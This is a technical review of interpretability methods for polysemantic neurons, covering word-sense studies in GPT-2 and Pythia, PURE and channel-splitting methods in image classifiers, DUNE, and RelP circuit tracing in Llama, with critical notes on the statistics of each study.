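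The ratio falls with depth, from 0.74 in GPT-2's first layer to 0.29 in its last, so the word's share of the effect drops from about 87 to 65 per cent. Ait Hou and Hwa also computed the ratio for GPT-2's raw token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer, and got 0.71. They take the slightly higher value in the first layer as evidence that the network amplifies the overlap. But every later layer is below 0.71, so a simpler reading is that the overlap starts with the shared input and the layers gradually reduce it.

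Some of the overlap may also come from the position of the clues to a word's meaning. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so in "The bank of the river was muddy", its activations at "bank" cannot depend on "river". Ordinary prose has clues on both sides of a word, so GPT-2 may often process "bank" before the text has made its meaning clear. This cannot be the whole explanation, because BERT and ELECTRA use the words on both sides and still show more overlap from shared words than from shared meanings.

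Neurons that detect word forms account for some of the apparent polysemanticity. About 57 per cent of the input pairs that activated neurons flagged as polysemantic shared a word form, but the dataset consisted of ambiguous words. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for neurons that detect word forms, only about 10 per cent of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 lost the label, a figure they call a conservative lower bound.

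They also report that the word-form signal is compact, since removing 20 directions from the activations cut R by 37 per cent in GPT-2 and by 51 per cent in Pythia-1B. However, the published figures for this test are inconsistent, because the changes listed for the word-only and meaning-only pairs would widen the gap between them, but the gap is listed as shrinking.

### Neurons that distinguish the meanings

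The ratio describes a whole layer. For single neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa use a sense selectivity index:

SSI = |μ_A − μ_B| / s

where μ_A and μ_B are the neuron's average activations on the two meanings of a word, and s is the typical spread of its activations within each meaning. A neuron that averages 4 on loan sentences and 1 on river sentences, with a spread of 1, has an index of 3. If the averages are 4 and 3.8, the index is 0.2. Ait Hou and Hwa call a neuron sense-selective above 2, and sense-blind below 0.5 if it is also more active than the median neuron.

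In almost every layer reported, fewer than 1 per cent of neurons were sense-selective. The exception was the first layer of Pythia-1B, with 1.8 per cent. In GPT-2 the figure was 0.7 to 0.9 per cent. Some of these neurons may have passed by chance, because the samples were small. If a neuron's activations are normally distributed and don't depend on the meaning, its index will still exceed 2 about 1.3 per cent of the time with five sentences per meaning, and 0.03 per cent of the time with ten, which is close to the study's average.

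The contrast was much starker with probes, which predicted the meaning with 91.1 per cent accuracy from sense-selective neurons, 68.9 per cent from random neurons and 41.9 per cent from sense-blind ones. The probes identified the word about equally well from every group, with around 85 per cent accuracy.

An accuracy of 41.9 per cent is worse than guessing between two equally common meanings, and the testing method may be responsible. Each probe trained on all the sentences except one, then classified the one left out. With ten sentences per meaning, leaving out a loan sentence leaves nine about loans and ten about rivers, so a probe that has learned nothing will tend to choose the river meaning, which is wrong. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes how this can push an uninformative classifier below chance. The 91.1 per cent may be too high if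 the sentences used to pick the selective neurons were also used to test the probe.

A larger test of 20 words in Wikipedia sentences found a much smaller gap. The most selective quarter of GPT-2's neurons predicted the meaning with 89.8 per cent accuracy, and the sense-blind neurons with 83.6 per cent. Unless much of the 83.6 per cent comes from guessing each word's most common meaning, neurons that barely distinguish the meanings individually can do so quite well together.

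Ait Hou and Hwa also tested whether GPT-2 uses these neurons. For 53 words, they replaced the activations of 142 neurons at the target word with their averages and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts text less well. Specificity is the difference between the perplexity changes for a word's two meanings.

| Neurons ablated | Specificity | Change on meaning A | Change on meaning B |
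|---|---|---|---|
| selective for B | 2.52 | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| selective for A | 0.66 | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| random | 0.32 | −0.64 | −0.32 |
| sense-blind | 0.24 | −0.07 | +0.17 |

On average, ablating the selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific as ablating the sense-blind ones. Most of this advantage comes from meaning B. Ablating the neurons selective for A was only about twice as specific as ablating random neurons, and ablating the random neurons changed the perplexity on meaning A more. The advantage also seems to shrink in larger models. Ablating selective neurons changed the output distribution three to five times as much as ablating other groups in models of up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models of 12 and 13 billion.

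Ait Hou and Hwa agree that sense-blind neurons may be useful, and say they probably represent the word before the model resolves its meaning. They argue only that these neurons are not evidence of superposition, because they encode a word form rather than two compressed concepts. That seems right for the two meanings of "bank", but a neuron that is sense-blind for "bank" might also respond to "violin". Comparing the two meanings of "bank" would not reveal that such a neuron is polysemantic.

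### Similar activations, different predictions

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (August 2026), Scott, Pat and Liesaputra studied where in a network the meanings of an ambiguous word separate. They compared pairs of sentences in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, using the hidden state (the full list of numbers that one layer passes to the next) rather than single neurons. At each layer, they also converted the hidden state into a prediction of the next token, as if that layer were the last.

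In all three models, the two hidden states moved apart in the middle layers and then partly came back together, while the predictions kept diverging. In GPT-2, the average cosine distance between the states (1 minus their similarity) rose from 0.07 in early layers to 0.22 in middle layers, then fell to 0.17 in late layers. The divergence between the predictions rose from 2.1 to 10.7 and then to 16.5. Ait Hou and Hwa likewise found that neuron activations were least similar in the middle layers. High similarity in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that a model has merged two meanings.

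Scott and colleagues also swapped hidden states between the two sentences and let the model continue. After a swap in a late layer, about 95 per cent of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence the state came from. Some of this match is guaranteed, because the model computes its prediction at a token from the final layer's hidden state there. The middle layers are more informative, and their match was between 66 and 79 per cent for words with unrelated meanings.

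The swap requires the ambiguous word to have the same position in both sentences, so Scott and colleagues wrote pairs such as "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". But all three models process text from left to right, and these sentences are identical up to and including "bank", so every activation at "bank" is identical too. The meanings can only separate at a later token. Studying a neuron at "bank" therefore requires putting the clue first, as in "For money, I went to the bank" and "For fishing, I went to the bank".

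To check that position and word order didn't explain the distances, they compared "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" with "cat" in "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers, the distance was 0.22, compared with 0.55 for ambiguous words. But the two cat sentences contain the same words, whereas the sentences for an ambiguous word often share few words. A fairer baseline would be two different sentences that use "bank" in the same sense, which is the first condition in Ait Hou and Hwa's design.

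### How finely to cut the contexts

Contexts that are too broad each mix several concepts, while contexts that are too narrow have few examples each and make differences in wording look like different concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa kept to broad distinctions by using only pairs of meanings that are far apart in WordNet, a database of word meanings. They also excluded 31 common verbs, such as "make" and "take", whose listed senses differ more in grammar than in meaning.

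It makes sense to start the same way, by comparing sentences about loans with sentences about rivers, and to divide further only when the data support it. In the loan sentences, "bank" can mean the company or its building. A researcher could split the loan sentences by these two meanings and compare the neuron's activations on the two halves. If the activations differ no more than they do between two random halves, or if the difference disappears on new sentences, the finer split isn't justified.

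Every cut to the sample also makes chance findings more likely. GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons per layer. By the same calculation as before, with ten sentences per meaning, about one of them would pass as sense-selective by chance. With five sentences, about 41 would, which is more than the 22 to 27 that actually passed in each layer.

How to divide texts into contexts also depends on the question, because one text belongs to several contexts at once. In *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, Nordfors (2026) crossed three properties of a text: topic, language and the abstract pattern it describes, such as a tipping point. One text described the sudden collapse of an ecosystem. When Nordfors silenced the neurons assigned to tipping points in Qwen3.8-27B, the model still placed the text in ecology but no longer named the pattern. With the ecology neurons silenced instead, the model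 still described a critical threshold but identified the subject as biophysics.

Each set held around 4 per cent of the model's neurons. Most neurons contributed to several patterns or topics, so single neurons could not be separated, but the sets could. The evidence is limited to 14 chosen texts, and Nordfors does not disclose how the neurons were assigned to the sets. The damage also extended beyond the targeted pattern, since without the tipping-point neurons the model described the ecology text as nonsense.

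### CSP-Atlas: keeping only what every context shares

*CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) varies the context much further. Wilam studied a small transformer that OpenAI trained on Python code, in which most units output exactly zero on any given input. The concepts were 43 constructs, such as "for" loops and "import" statements, and 63 built-in names, such as "print" and "len". Wilam generated 50 snippets of code for each of 1,276 pairs of a construct and a built-in name, varying the variable names and the surrounding code. A "neuron" here is one of the 2,048 numbers that the second half of each layer outputs, measured at the snippet's last token.

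The method then works as follows:

1. For each pair, keep the neurons that activate above a threshold in a large enough share of the 50 snippets, for example 80 per cent.
2. For each concept, keep only the neurons that passed with every one of its companions. For "for" loops, these are the built-in names that appear with them.
3. Run checker prompts that contain the keyword without the construct, such as "break" in a comment or inside the name "breakdown_count".
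4. Sort the neurons into those that respond only to the construct, only to the keyword, or to both.

Wilam calls the result of step 2 a universal circuit. It is a list of neurons that activate reliably, and Wilam did not trace their connections or test what they cause.

The checker prompts separated constructs from built-in names. At the highest threshold, in the layer where the contrast was clearest, about 60 per cent of the neurons for constructs did not respond to the keyword alone, compared with none of the neurons for built-in names. But the samples are small. The 62.5 per cent that Wilam reports for the six one-line statements, which include "break" and "import", is 10 neurons out of 16. The checker prompts may also differ from the main snippets in more than the construct, since the published examples are single short lines, whereas many of the main snippets put the code inside a function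 or class. A neuron that responds to longer, nested code could therefore be mistaken for a neuron for the construct.

Keeping only the neurons that respond in every context is a sensible way to remove accidental responses, but it also discards many neurons, because a neuron is excluded if it doesn't respond with even one companion. Each construct has about 30 companions on average. If a neuron has a 95 per cent chance of passing with each one, and the chances are independent, it will pass with all 30 only 21 per cent of the time (0.95³⁰).

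The method is least reliable for shared neurons. It drops neurons whose role depends on the context, and it can keep polysemantic ones without marking them. For example, a neuron might help process "for" loops over numbers and, through another circuit, "import" statements. If it is inactive in loops over dictionaries, step 2 removes it from the list for "for" loops, even though it contributes to some of them. If it activates in every loop and every "import" statement, it stays on both lists, and only comparing the lists would show that it is shared.

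Wilam acknowledges part of this for built-in names, saying that the procedure removes a name's role in any particular construct "by design". That may be one reason "print" looks like a mere keyword. The separate results for each pair from step 1 are more useful for splitting a shared neuron than the list that remains after step 2.

### A checklist for a context set

- **Vary the wording.** Use at least ten sentences per meaning, and more if the contexts are narrow. Try not to take them all from one source. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) used pairs of texts on the same topic, written by 14 language models, and kept a pair only if every model that contributed to it agreed on whether the concept was present.
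- **Control for word form in both directions.** Include the word without the concept, and the concept without the word. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) offers ready-made pairs of sentences that use a word in the same or a different meaning, limited to words that are a single token in GPT-2.
- **Match position and length, and put the clue first.** In a model that reads from left to right, nothing after the target word can affect the activations at that word.
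- **Check for topic.** Measure the neuron at a neutral word in the same sentences. If it separates the two groups there as well, it may be responding to the subject of the text.
- **Hold out examples.** Choose neurons on one set of sentences and test them on another. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls the failure to do this circular analysis, or "double dipping".
- **Hold out whole words where possible.** *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which trained probes to count letters, allowed no word from the training data into the test data, so a probe could not succeed by memorising words.
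- **Try a task with no meaning in it.** *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones may only be memorising words.

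## Splitting a neuron in an image model by its inputs

Contexts show when a neuron activates, but two contexts may activate it through the same circuit. *PURE* (Purifying Representations; Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) instead sorts a neuron's inputs by what drives the neuron. The method applies the shared-node hypothesis. If several circuits pass through a neuron, images that activate it through different circuits should do so through different neurons in the layer below.

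The method has five steps:

1. Find the 100 images that activate the neuron most.
2. For each image, calculate how much every neuron in the layer below contributed to the activation.
3. Sort the 100 lists of contributions into k clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres so that each list lies as close as possible to its nearest centre.
4. Treat each cluster as a virtual neuron, represented by its centre.
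5. For a new image, calculate the contributions and assign the image to the nearest centre.

The contribution of lower neuron i is

Rᵢ = aᵢ × ∂a/∂aᵢ

where aᵢ is that neuron's activation, a is the activation of the neuron under study, and the derivative measures how fast a changes with aᵢ. If a ReLU neuron is active and receives the lower neurons directly, the derivative is simply the weight between them. Rᵢ is then exactly what neuron i adds to the weighted sum.

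### The method on N1

N1 in the toy network adds the cat and car inputs. Suppose these inputs can now vary in strength, and we have two images of cats and two of cars.

| Image | N1 | Contribution of cat input | Contribution of car input |
|---|---|---|---|
| car, weaker | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| cat, weaker | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| cat, stronger | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| car, stronger | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

Running k-means on the contributions with k = 2 separates the cats from the cars. It puts one centre at (1, 0), the average of the cats, and the other at (0, 1), the average of the cars. No threshold on N1's activation can separate them, because the cars have both the lowest and the highest values.

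A new image of a faint cat, with contributions (0.5, 0), is 0.5 from the cat centre and 1.12 from the car centre, so it goes to the cat virtual neuron. An image of a cat and a car, with contributions (0.6, 0.5), is 0.64 from the cat centre and 0.78 from the car centre, so it goes there too, even though the car supplied 45 per cent of the activation. Sorting whole images this way works best when the two concepts rarely appear together.

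### Results on three image classifiers

Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They studied the penultimate layer, which has 512 neurons in ResNet-34 and 2,048 in the other two. Each neuron is a channel, which applies the same weights at every position in the image. Its activation on an image is its highest value at any position.

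Neuron 1929 in ResNet-50 responds to both lipstick and boars. With two clusters, PURE put the lipstick images in one and the boar images in the other. It also separated printed letters from orcas in neuron 1381. Dreyer and colleagues chose these examples, but they also show five neurons picked at random. Two looked monosemantic, two split cleanly, and the last seemed to have three meanings, which two clusters could not separate properly.

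To score the splits, the researchers cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron. They then converted the crops into vectors with CLIP, a model that places similar images close together, and calculated two averages:

- **Intra-cluster distance:** the average distance between two crops in the same cluster.
- **Inter-cluster distance:** the average distance between two crops in different clusters.

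A good split has a low intra-cluster distance and a high inter-cluster distance. In the N1 example, with contributions used in place of CLIP vectors, separating cats from cars gives an intra-cluster distance of 0.30 and an inter-cluster distance of 1.42. Splitting the images at an activation of 1 instead puts a cat and a car in each cluster, and the distances become 1.42 and 0.87. This split is wrong, because its inter-cluster distance is smaller than its intra-cluster distance.

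Dreyer and colleagues compared PURE with two other ways of clustering the same images. One used the activations of the neuron's whole layer, following an earlier method that derives concept vectors from such clusters. The other used vectors from DINOv2, a separate image model, as a stand-in for an ideal visual separation. With two clusters in ResNet-101, PURE separated the crops better than whole-layer activations did, and almost as well as DINOv2, even though DINOv2 received the crops and PURE worked from the full images. PURE also beat whole-layer activations in ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 for every number of clusters from two to five.

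However, the evaluation used the same 100 images per neuron that PURE had clustered, so it doesn't test step 5, the assignment of new images.

Splitting made a large difference for only a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons. La Rosa and colleagues judged a much larger share, 85 per cent, to be polysemantic, but they used a different test and the full range of activations, not just the top 100 images.

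### Why whole-layer activations mislead

The activations of a whole layer reflect everything in the image, including things that have no effect on the neuron under study. For example, neuron 1028 in the ResNet experiments responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of the images that activate it also contain aeroplanes or boats, which change the activations of other neurons in the layer. Clustering images by the whole layer's activations can therefore separate two images that activate neuron 1028 for the same reason.

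The toy network has the same problem. Suppose a boat of strength 1 appears next to the weaker cat. N1 and N2 then have activations (0.9, 1.0), compared with (1.1, 0) for the other cat and (0.8, 0.8) for the weaker car. The cat with the boat is at distance 0.22 from the car and 1.02 from the other cat, so k-means groups it with the cars. The contributions to N1 are still 0.9 from the cat input and 0 from the car input, because the boat input does not feed N1.

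To check this on real neurons, Dreyer and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of a neuron's top 50 images, separately using CLIP, whole-layer activations and contributions. The contribution distances correlated more strongly with the CLIP distances than the activation distances did.

When many of a neuron's top images belong to one class, whole-layer clustering tends to put that class in one cluster and everything else in the other, because the images in the class resemble each other in most respects. Using contributions does not completely prevent this. PURE made the same mistake for neuron 614, whose images included many lacewings, and for neuron 1055, whose images included many buckeyes.

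In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) found similar evidence in the language model GPT-2 Small. Foote multiplied each input to a neuron by the neuron's weight for it, then clustered texts by the results. Compared with clustering by unweighted inputs, the typical distance within clusters fell from 0.31 to 0.21, and the distance between clusters rose from 0.63 to 0.73. But Foote measured each set of clusters in its own space, so these distances do not prove that the weighted clusters group the texts more correctly.

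### Choices left to the user

K-means returns as many clusters as the user requests, even for a monosemantic neuron. Neuron 1177 in ResNet-50 appears to have three meanings, so using two clusters barely reduced the intra-cluster distance. Increasing k until this distance looks small doesn't reliably find the number of meanings, because smaller clusters are usually tighter even when the neuron has only one meaning.

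Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, try every number from two to five and keep the one with the highest silhouette score. They apply this to CLIP vectors of image patches, but it works for contributions too. The silhouette of one image is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other images in its cluster and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score for the split is the average over all images. For the four images of N1, two clusters score 0.79. Three clusters, with each car on its own, score 0.42 if an image alone in its cluster counts as 0, as is usual.

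The silhouette score requires at least two clusters, so researchers cannot use it alone to decide whether to leave a neuron whole. They also need to know what score to expect by chance. Gupta and Kumar estimate this by rotating all the vectors together at random, but rotation preserves the distances between vectors, so any given split keeps the same score. A better baseline would be artificial data with the same overall spread and no clusters.

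PURE uses contributions from only the preceding layer, so it can miss differences further back. The toy network's car readout, ReLU(N1 + N2 − 1), is 1 for a car and also for a cat with a boat. N1 and N2 contribute 1 each in both cases, so clustering by their contributions cannot separate the two images. One layer further back, the car input contributes 2 for the car image, while the cat and boat inputs contribute 1 each for the other image. Dreyer and colleagues leave clustering on deeper circuits to future work.

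**The attribution rule.** Activation times derivative gives the exact terms of the weighted sum over a single layer, but only an estimate over several layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the more general method behind PURE, passes a neuron's activation back one layer at a time and divides it among the lower neurons in proportion to what each contributed. Its several variants for different kinds of layer may give different clusters.

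K-means can also group images by how large their contributions are rather than by which inputs they come from. Suppose three cat images contribute (10, 0), (9, 0) and (1, 0), and a car image contributes (0, 1). With two clusters, k-means groups the third cat image with the car. Dividing each list of contributions by its length prevents this, since all three cat images become (1, 0). This matters most when images are sampled from the whole range of activations, because the top 100 images are likely to be closer in strength.

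### Judging a split with another model's embeddings

CLIP's measure of how similar two images are may not match how the classifier treats them. Neuron 271 in ResNet-50 seems to detect triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, but the contributions to the neuron are similar for both. If the neuron does detect triangles, PURE is right to group these images together, but it gets a worse CLIP score as a result. Dreyer and colleagues recognise this, and ask whether the aim should be to separate images that look different or images that the model treats differently.

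Human judgement is one way to check such scores. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), also led by Dreyer, asked people whether a neuron's example images showed one concept, two, or three or more. After filtering, 85 of 108 sets of responses remained. The paper's embedding-based measure of polysemanticity generally matched the answers better than the increase in similarity after clustering, which is close to the measure PURE uses to find polysemantic neurons. Still, people looking at the images of neuron 271 might also report two concepts, dogs and windmills. Neither people nor CLIP can tell from the images whether the rest of the network treats the two clusters differently.

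### Splitting a channel by rewriting its weights

PURE only sorts the images and doesn't change the network, so a virtual neuron has no activation of its own to visualise or change. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), Hesse, Fischer and colleagues instead rewrite the weights to split one channel into several without changing the network's output.

Their algorithm first uses ImageNet's class labels to find a suitable channel. A channel counts as relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3 per cent of the class's score in at least 75 per cent of the class's images. This test is strict, because the average share in a layer of 2,048 channels is about 0.05 per cent.

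A channel relevant to two classes may detect something they share, such as fur in two breeds of dog. To rule this out, the algorithm averages the contributions from the layer below over each class's images, and treats the channel as polysemantic if the cosine similarity between the two averages is below 0.5. Hesse and colleagues chose this cut-off by hand, after checking that nearly all pairs of classes below it were unrelated in WordNet.

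The algorithm then replaces the channel with three new ones:

1. The first keeps the original weights, except those from lower channels that contribute mainly to the second class.
2. The second keeps the original weights, except those from lower channels that contribute mainly to the first class.
3. The third, called the residual, keeps only the weights that belong to neither class in particular.

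Adding the first two new channels and subtracting the third gives back the original channel. For example, suppose N1 had a third input, "edge", that is equally strong for cats and cars. The new channels would be cat + edge, car + edge, and edge. For a cat of strength 1 with an edge of 0.2, the channels are 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and 1.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2, the original value. This works only before the ReLU, because applying a ReLU to each part can change the total.

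In ResNet-50, channel 1660 was relevant to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Its cosine similarity was 0.47, so it only just qualified. After the split, one new channel behaved like the original on clocks and barely responded to cauliflowers, and the other did the reverse. Feature visualisation of the original channel mixed clock parts with cauliflower patterns. The visualisations of the new channels mostly separated the two, though faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock channel.

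Hesse and colleagues then measured every channel in the penultimate layer that met their definition, on images the algorithm had not used for the split. The table gives the average activation of each new channel as a percentage of the original channel's.

| Images | First channel | Second channel | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| first class | 114 | −9 | 0 |
| second class | −21 | 125 | 0 |

The separation is clear and holds on new images. In each row, the first two numbers minus the residual should equal 100, but they equal 105 and 104, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

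Any division of the weights that adds up to the original preserves the output, even a random one, so the unchanged output is not evidence that the split is correct.

The algorithm cannot split a channel whose concepts occur within the same class. For neuron 4e:55, averaging over classes could at best separate the cats from the cars, since cat faces and cat legs appear in the same images. For the same reason, Hesse and colleagues expect the method to work better in later layers, where concepts match the classes more closely. The algorithm also handles only two concepts at a time, though the paper suggests applying it repeatedly. Like PURE, it has trouble with concepts that reach the channel through largely the same lower channels. It misses them because their average contributions are too similar to pass the test.

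### Splitting without class labels

Some of the same researchers have since removed the need for class labels. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) combine PURE's clustering with weight rewriting. For each neuron, they take the image positions that activate it most, scale the contributions at those positions to equal length, and cluster them. Their main experiment used 400,000 positions per neuron, which included much weaker activations than 100 images would. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups without needing their number in advance and leaves out ambiguous points. It can also find a single group, in which case the neuron is not split.

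DUNE then creates one new unit per cluster. Each weight goes to the units for the clusters in which its lower neuron contributes clearly more than in the others. If there are no such clusters, all the units share the weight equally. In the edge example, the units would be cat + edge/2 and car + edge/2. They add up to the original neuron, so DUNE needs no residual channel.

Bağcı and colleagues tested this method on the last layer of DINOv2, where it produced about eight units per original neuron. Comparing these units with a random division of the weights shows how much the clusters matter.

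| Units | Similarity of top images | Predictability from one concept |
|---|---|---|
| original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| random division | 35.7 | 13.4 |
| DUNE with k-means | 52.7 | 35.6 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 |

The first score is the average similarity between a unit's 100 most activating images, measured with DINOv2's vectors. The second is how well the presence of a single concept, chosen to describe the unit, predicts the unit's activation on new images. This score is a correlation multiplied by 100, so even DUNE's 34.1 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Random division raises the predictability score only slightly and does not raise the similarity score, so having more units is not enough to explain the gain.

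The same experiment shows the risk of judging a split by embeddings. When Bağcı and colleagues clustered DINOv2's activations directly and used the cluster centres as detectors, the similarity score rose to 80.1, well above DUNE's, but the predictability score was only 25.7. The detectors came from the same vectors that the similarity score uses, which gave them an advantage on that score alone.

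DUNE splits each neuron separately, so units from different neurons may represent the same concept. It also covers only linear layers and 1×1 convolutions, which process each position separately.

The results were less clear when Bağcı and colleagues applied DUNE to small language models. In one layer of Gemma 3 270M, it produced about 26 units per neuron. Written descriptions predicted when these units were active with a score of 75.9, compared with 62.1 for the original neurons. But when a language model had to find the one passage out of five that did not activate a unit, it scored 20.8 for the units and 20.3 for the original neurons, where guessing would score 20. The units' score rose to 38.3 when they counted as active only above 75 per cent of their maximum activation. The units therefore seem to have clearer meanings at high activations than at low ones.

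## Tracing a neuron's circuits in a language model

PURE sorts images using contributions to a neuron from the layer below. These contributions are not enough in a language model, because a neuron may depend on words from much earlier in the text and affect a word that comes much later.

Current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it in two steps. First, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, and each head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much it copies from that token. Then the MLP, the block that contains the layer's neurons, processes each token separately. A neuron's input therefore comes only from the residual stream at its own token, but that stream already contains information from earlier tokens and from every earlier layer.

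In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", but a language model predicts it at "cabinet". *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traces how Pythia-1B, a small open model, makes the verb agree. Ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns. One attention head carries this information to the last token, where eight neurons in later layers raise or lower the scores of the possible verbs. Replacing this circuit's activations with averages removed 78 per cent of the model's preference for the correct verb.

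To test whether a subject neuron acts through a particular head, Yao and colleagues changed the neuron's activation and measured the effect on the verb. They then repeated the change while holding fixed what the head copied from the subject. If the preference for "are" shifts by 1.0 the first time and by 0.2 the second, the head carries 80 per cent of the neuron's effect. The same test could show whether a polysemantic neuron acts through different heads in different contexts.

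Long-distance effects are common. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the strongest activations of 128 random neurons per layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct back to the tokens that caused them. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. The researchers also identified the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the model's score for the next token, and in the first layer that neuron was at an earlier token more than half of the time. Both measurements exclude the start-of-text token, which received most of the attribution in later layers.

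A neuron can also act at several positions in one sentence. In sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have", the activations of one neuron in layer 19 of Llama at "secretaries", "near" and "cars" all contribute to the choice of verb. A context in a language model is therefore a position in a text, and each position needs its own attribution.

### Activations before the down-projection

The tracing method behind ADAG comes from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They first had to decide which numbers in an MLP to treat as neurons.

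In Llama, the MLP computes two weighted sums of the residual stream for each neuron, called the gate g and the up value u. The neuron's activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g × σ(g)

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and σ is the sigmoid function that sparse probes also use. A matrix called the down-projection then combines the activations of all 14,336 neurons in the layer into the 4,096 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream.

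Earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features treated the 4,096 outputs as the neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the down-projection, and their circuits needed about a hundredth as many units. They suggest this is because the activations form a privileged basis and the mixed outputs do not.

A neuron of this kind can also have a negative activation, mainly because the up value can be negative, so automatic descriptions of Llama's neurons treat the two signs separately. Neuron 10436 in layer 28, written L28/N10436, is negative on years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about US presidents, and positive on days of the week. This resembles Shi and colleagues' code for storing two concepts in one number. Sorting contexts by the sign of the activation is therefore a quick first step that requires no tracing.

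### How RelP freezes the nonlinear steps

Tracing requires an estimate of how much each neuron contributed to the output. PURE's formula, activation times gradient, becomes unreliable over many nonlinear layers. RelP (relevance patching) makes the network linear for one input at a time. It runs the model normally, then computes the gradients while holding part of each nonlinear step at the value it had on that input.

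| Step | What it does | What RelP holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | divides the residual stream by its overall size | the divisor |
| SiLU | multiplies g by σ(g) | σ(g) |
| Attention | adds up information from earlier tokens, using weights | the weights |

One nonlinear step remains, because the MLP multiplies the gate by the up value. Suppose the word "loan" sets a neuron's gate to 2 and the word "bank" sets its up value to 3. Since σ(2) is 0.88, the activation is 2 × 0.88 × 3, or about 5.3. Activation times gradient would attribute the full 5.3 to each word, for a total of twice the activation. RelP halves the gradient wherever two such values multiply, so each word gets about 2.6 and the total matches the activation. The equal split is only a convention, because neither word would activate the neuron without the other.

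With these changes, the score of a neuron v on input x is

RelP(v) = v(x) × ∂m/∂v

where v(x) is its activation and m is the quantity to explain. For the agreement task, m is the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". Language models give every possible next token such a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities.

This formula compares the neuron's activation with zero. If a matching sentence has the opposite answer, such as "The parent" for "The parents", one can replace v(x) with the difference between the neuron's activations on the two sentences. A neuron that is equally active on both then scores zero, which removes neurons that respond to parents in general and keeps those that respond to grammatical number.

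A connection between two neurons gets a score in the same way. For a source neuron s and a later target neuron t,

RelP(s→t) = s(x) × ∂t/∂s

Flow(s→t) = RelP(s→t) / t(x) × RelP(t)

The first line estimates how much of the target's activation came from the source. The second converts this into a contribution to the output. If the target's activation is 8, the source supplies 2 of it, and the target's own score is 4, the flow is 2/8 × 4 = 1. Dividing by t(x) also works for neurons with negative activations, since a source that supplies −2 of an activation of −8 still accounts for a quarter of it.

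When scoring connections, Arora and colleagues block gradients that pass through neurons in the layers between the source and the target. Each score then covers only the direct connection, which includes any route through attention.

For a polysemantic neuron, RelP(s→t) is equivalent to PURE's contributions. A researcher could compute it for every earlier neuron and token in each context, then cluster the results. PURE does not measure which later neurons the neuron influences, but the flows out of the neuron would show this.

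Because RelP holds the attention weights fixed, it can show that a head copied information from "loan" to "bank", but not why the head attended to "loan". If two circuits differ in how they direct attention, the neurons responsible for the difference will be missing from both traced circuits.

### How accurate the scores are

RelP only approximates a component's effect. Activation patching measures the effect directly, by replacing the component's activation with the value from another input and running the model again. That takes one run per component, whereas RelP scores all components in a single backward pass. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on eight models. RelP matched activation patching better than an earlier gradient method did, particularly for the residual stream and for the output of whole MLPs. A single neuron is a smaller component than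 either of these, and Yao and colleagues treat its RelP score as a hypothesis to check by intervention.

On a benchmark for finding circuits made of attention heads and MLPs, RelP had the same average error in Llama 3.1 as a simpler gradient method, although it was better on the hardest task. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, later beat every gradient method they tested on that benchmark by training a mask that ranks the components. But each mask gives one ranking for a whole dataset, so comparing a neuron's roles would require sorting the contexts first and training a mask for each group. Gradient methods therefore remain more useful for discovering the groups.

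### Subject-verb agreement with about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues tested neuron circuits on four kinds of sentence, from "The parents are" to "The athlete that the managers like does". For each kind, they computed RelP scores for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring neurons, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs.

Two measures describe how well such a circuit accounts for the behaviour. Let m be the average preference for the correct verb.

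- **Faithfulness** is (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m with the full model − m with no neurons). The best value is 1.
- **Completeness** is the same fraction, but with everything except the circuit left intact in place of the circuit alone. The best value is 0, because the rest of the model should not be able to do the task.

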